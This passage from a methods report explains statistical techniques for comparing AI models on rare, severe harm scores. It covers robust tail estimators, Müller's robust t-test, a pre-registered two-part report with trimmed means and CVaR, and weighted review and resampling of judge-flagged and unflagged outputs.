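The outside information is a prior distribution for the tail index ξ, derived from 100,000 other users who had spent over $2,000. The prior is centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.04, which makes it about as informative as 1,450 exceedances.

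To test the method, they took 200 subsamples of 50,000 users from two groups of more than ten million and compared each estimate with the mean of the full group. For thresholds above $500, the typical error was 20% to 40% of the ordinary mean's error. The usual standard error of the ordinary mean was about a third of its actual error. Without the outside information, a fast version of the method did far worse than the ordinary mean at high thresholds. In two of four real experiments, switching from the ordinary mean to this method changed whether the difference looked significant.

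Borrowing a tail index makes sense at eBay because a small change to a web page hardly affects who makes a very large purchase. But two AI models may differ most in their tails, and a shared tail index would make their estimates more similar.

Neither method suits the running example. For model A with *k* = 50, Peng's formula gives a mean of 1.36, compared with the sample mean of 1.98. With *k* = 40 it gives 4.56, and with *k* = 39 the fitted curve has no finite mean. Like the peaks-over-threshold fits, both methods are better suited to scores with no upper limit, such as forecasting errors.

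### Which estimators win on real experiments

Researchers rarely know the true difference between two groups in a real experiment, so they can't easily tell whether a robust estimator is more accurate. Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Applications to Heavy-Tailed Response Data*, using 699 experiments on Amazon's supply chain. They split each experiment at random, applied the estimator under test to one part, and compared the result with the plain difference in means in the other. Because the plain difference is noisy but unbiased, the squared gap between the two results equals, on average, the estimator's own squared error plus a noise term that is the same for every estimator.

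The plain difference in means performed worse than every alternative in the main comparison. Winsorizing 0.1% at each end improved on it by a large amount, and a median-of-means estimator with 1,000 blocks improved on it slightly. The best method combined winsorizing with a regression that gave less weight to products with high expected demand.

Taddy and colleagues found that winsorizing did worse than the ordinary mean unless the limit was above $2,000. The two results are compatible, since a limit of $2,000 affected fewer than 0.05% of users in the typical group. Amazon's experiments also compared similar groups, so winsorizing would have lowered both means by similar amounts, and most of the bias would have canceled in the difference between them. For models A and B, the bias would not cancel, because winsorizing lowers A's mean and leaves B's unchanged.

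The Amazon comparison also favours caution, which may be undesirable in a safety test. If most of the true effects were tiny, an estimator that always returned zero would score well too. Tripuraneni and colleagues judged three estimators, none of them winsorized, by the financial results of the decisions each led to, and found no significant difference.

### Müller's more robust t-test

Other methods keep the ordinary difference in means and change only the test. Müller (2020), in *A More Robust t-Test*, separates the eight highest and eight lowest observations from the rest. The average of the remaining observations should be close to normal because the extremes are gone, but removing them also moves its centre. In the Pareto example, the lower 95% of scores average 1.99 although the overall mean is 3.00. If the true mean is zero and only the upper tail is heavy, the observations below a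 cut-off *w* have the mean

$$-\frac{P(W>w)\,E[W\mid W>w]}{1-P(W>w)}$$

Extreme value theory describes the sixteen extremes and gives the size of this shift. The test then measures how well a proposed mean fits the extremes and the middle average together. Müller computed the rejection rule numerically so that the false-positive rate stays at or very near 5% across a wide range of tails with finite variance. Widely spaced extremes make the test more conservative, even when the largest of them is not very large. A bootstrap lacks this protection because its resamples never contain a score above the highest observed one. Müller proved that the bootstrap converges no faster than the normal approximation when the variance is finite but the third moment is infinite.

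To compare two models with equal numbers of prompts, let *D* be the difference between their sample means. The evaluator converts each score *x* to

$$D+2(x-\bar x_A)\ \text{ for model A},\qquad D-2(x-\bar x_B)\ \text{ for model B}$$

and applies the one-sample test to the combined list. The converted scores average *D*, and an ordinary t-test on them is almost the same as Welch's.

Müller simulated two groups with 500 observations in total. For five skewed distributions, the ordinary test had false-positive rates of 5.7% to 8.3%, while the new test had rates of 4.1% to 4.2%. With only 100 observations, the new test's rate reached 7.8% in the hardest case, a narrow bulk with a 5% share of skewed values. In a one-sample exercise on the incomes of 300 groups of mortgage applicants, the ordinary test with 100 observations had a false-positive rate below 10% in only about 40% of the groups, and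 the new test did much better.

This method has less power than the ordinary t-test. In the five skewed comparisons with 500 observations, its intervals were 26% to 54% longer than the ordinary ones. Much of the extra length was needed because the ordinary intervals were too short, but the new intervals were also 21% to 31% longer than t intervals with the correct error rate. A method whose intervals are 25% longer needs about 56% more data to reach the same precision. By design, the new test never rejects when the ordinary t-test does not, so it can remove significant findings but never add them. For normal data of this size, it loses almost no power.

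Müller published the test in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025. In AI evaluation, it would best suit fine-grained scores with a moderately heavy tail. Model A's scores do not fit its assumptions. The eight highest are all tied at 100, which a smooth tail would not produce, and the other two severe scores would stay in the middle group that the test treats as normal. Müller also points out that 5,000 observations may be only as informative as 50 if 99% of them are zero, and Model A has just ten severe outputs.

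### A two-part report

For bounded harm scores, it is simpler to report the bulk and the tail separately and leave them separate. Before anyone sees the scores, the evaluator writes down:

- the trimming fraction for the comparison of ordinary behaviour;
- the tail measure, with its level or threshold;
- the method for calculating each interval;
- the division of the 5% error rate between the two tests.

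With an equal division, which is the Bonferroni correction for two tests, each interval has 97.5% confidence and a normal critical value of 2.24.

Suppose the plan for comparing models A and B specified Yuen's test with 5% trimmed from each end, and the share of outputs scoring above 50 as the formal tail measure. The plan also included CVaR to describe how severe the tail is.

| Measure | A | B | A − B | 97.5% interval |
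|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% trimmed mean | 1.00 | 1.22 | −0.22 | −0.33 to −0.11 |
| Share of outputs above 50 | 1.0% | 0% | 1.0 points | 0.3 to 2.0 points |
| 95% CVaR | 21.6 | 2.0 | 19.6 | 7.8 to 35.3 |

The interval for the share combines the two models' Wilson intervals, and the CVaR interval comes from a paired bootstrap. A reader could conclude that A's ordinary outputs score slightly better and that A produces high-scoring outputs more often. The choice between the models depends on how much damage a severe output would do. The report does not show that B never produces severe outputs, and it cannot show whether A's ten scores are correct.

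The choice of tail measure affects how firm the second conclusion is. The bootstrap interval for CVaR does not account for failures that B's sample missed. The exact limits for the two CVaRs are separate at 95% confidence but narrowly overlap at 97.5%, where A's CVaR is at least 10.4 and B's is at most 10.6. An exact test of the two shares gives a p-value of about 0.002, well below 0.025. An evaluator who picked the tail measure after seeing these results could pick the one that supported the conclusion they wanted.

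A laboratory that will replace B with A only if A is significantly better on both measures can run each test at the full 5% level, with no adjustment for running two tests. A wrong replacement would require a false positive on a measure where A is not really better, and that happens at most 5% of the time.

Published evaluations already use most parts of this approach. Abhishek and colleagues reported means and CVaRs side by side and hid the models' identities from the judges. Zhou set the rules in advance and divided the 5% error rate among six pairs of models, but compared ordinary means. For online experiments, *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) combines Yuen's test, which compares trimmed means, with measurements from before the experiment to reduce noise. An older model's scores on the same prompts might also reduce noise in an AI evaluation.

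### Checking high scores and low scores

Reviewing only the high scores corrects false alarms but doesn't find the failures the judge missed, and these can bias a comparison. Suppose models A and B each produce ten severe outputs, and the judge flags nine of A's but only five of B's. Blind reviewers confirm all fourteen flags, so A appears almost twice as dangerous as B, although both produced the same number of severe outputs.

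Judges miss enough failures to matter. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026), one author rated 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels. The judge had caught 76% of the answers that the author considered failures.

The remedy is to check a random sample of low-scored outputs too, and to weight the results. Divide the *N* outputs into groups by judge score, with *N_h* outputs in group *h*, and let ȳ_h be the share of the checked outputs in that group that people call severe. The estimated rate is

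$$\hat\theta=\sum_h\frac{N_h}{N}\,\bar y_h$$

For example, reviewers check all ten of A's high-scored outputs and 200 of the other 990. They confirm that eight of the ten are severe and find one severe output among the 200. The estimated share of severe outputs is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.005, or about 1.3%. Counting only the high-scored outputs would give 0.8%, and the unweighted share among the 210 reviewed outputs would be 4.3%.

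Even if a check of the 200 found no severe outputs, there could still be as many as 13 among the 990, at 95% confidence. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a way to learn more from few labels, by estimating the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together from a small human-labelled set and a large judge-labelled one. One version of the method uses separate error rates for different parts of the input.

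In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested weighted sampling by judge score on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. After they divided the outputs into ten score groups, the best fixed correction based on the judge's scores reduced the squared error by only a further 1% to 5%. Giving some groups more labels than their size warranted helped in some datasets and hurt in others, especially where the judge was confident but human ratings varied. This is a reason not to neglect the low-scored group when measuring rare harms. When they used an early batch of labels to decide how to allocate the rest, nominal 95% intervals for the question-answering systems contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. None of these datasets measured severe harm.

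### Sampling again without biasing the estimate

Sampling more outputs on the prompts that led to severe ones can show whether a failure was a rare accident or a regular response, but combining the new outputs with the old ones takes care. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts each have a 20% chance of a severe output from A, and the rest have no chance of one. A's true rate of severe outputs is then 1%, and a first round with one output per prompt produces ten severe outputs on average. The evaluator then draws 50 new outputs on each of those ten prompts, and about 100 of the 500 are severe.

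| Calculation | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Pool all 1,500 outputs | 7.3% |
| Use new outputs for the ten prompts and first outputs for the rest | 0.2% |
| Use new outputs for the ten and for a random sample of the rest, weighted | 1.0% |

Pooling overstates the rate because the risky prompts now supply a third of the outputs. The second calculation understates it because 40 of the 50 risky prompts happened to produce a harmless output in the first round, and it counts their risk as zero. The weighted calculation gives every prompt a known chance of selection. If prompt *i* has a chance π_i and its new outputs average ȳ_i, the estimate is

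$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\bar y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where *S* is the set of selected prompts. The ten flagged prompts have π = 1. If the evaluator also picks 99 of the other 990 at random, those have π = 0.1, and each stands for ten prompts. The same formula works for average severity. For a comparison, both models should answer every selected prompt again, including prompts where only one of them failed.

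This design removes the bias, but it may not make the overall rate more precise. In the example, the rate's standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for the first round. This is because most of the risk lies in the 990 prompts and the sample contains only about four risky prompts. The extra outputs are more useful for measuring how often each model fails on the flagged prompts.

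Broadwater and Broadwater found this kind of hidden risk in real models. They gave 5,694 prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B five times each, and then 150 times each in a separate run. The share of unsafe answers was 7.5% in both runs, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe answers in the first run, 790 had at least one in the second.

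They also trained a classifier on the first run to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. The top-ranked 10% contained 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for Gemma 3n E4B. An evaluator could use this ranking to set the selection chances π_i, as long as none of them is zero. Broadwater and Broadwater used the ranking only to find failures, without reweighting. Angell and colleagues used weights to correct for oversampling within each prompt, but not across prompts.

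No published AI evaluation appears to combine blind checks of high and low scores, weighted resampling of prompts and a two-part comparison. The estimators of Peng and of Taddy and colleagues, and Müller's test, also seem untested on severity scores from language models. The evidence for how they perform comes from simulations and from online shopping and economic data.
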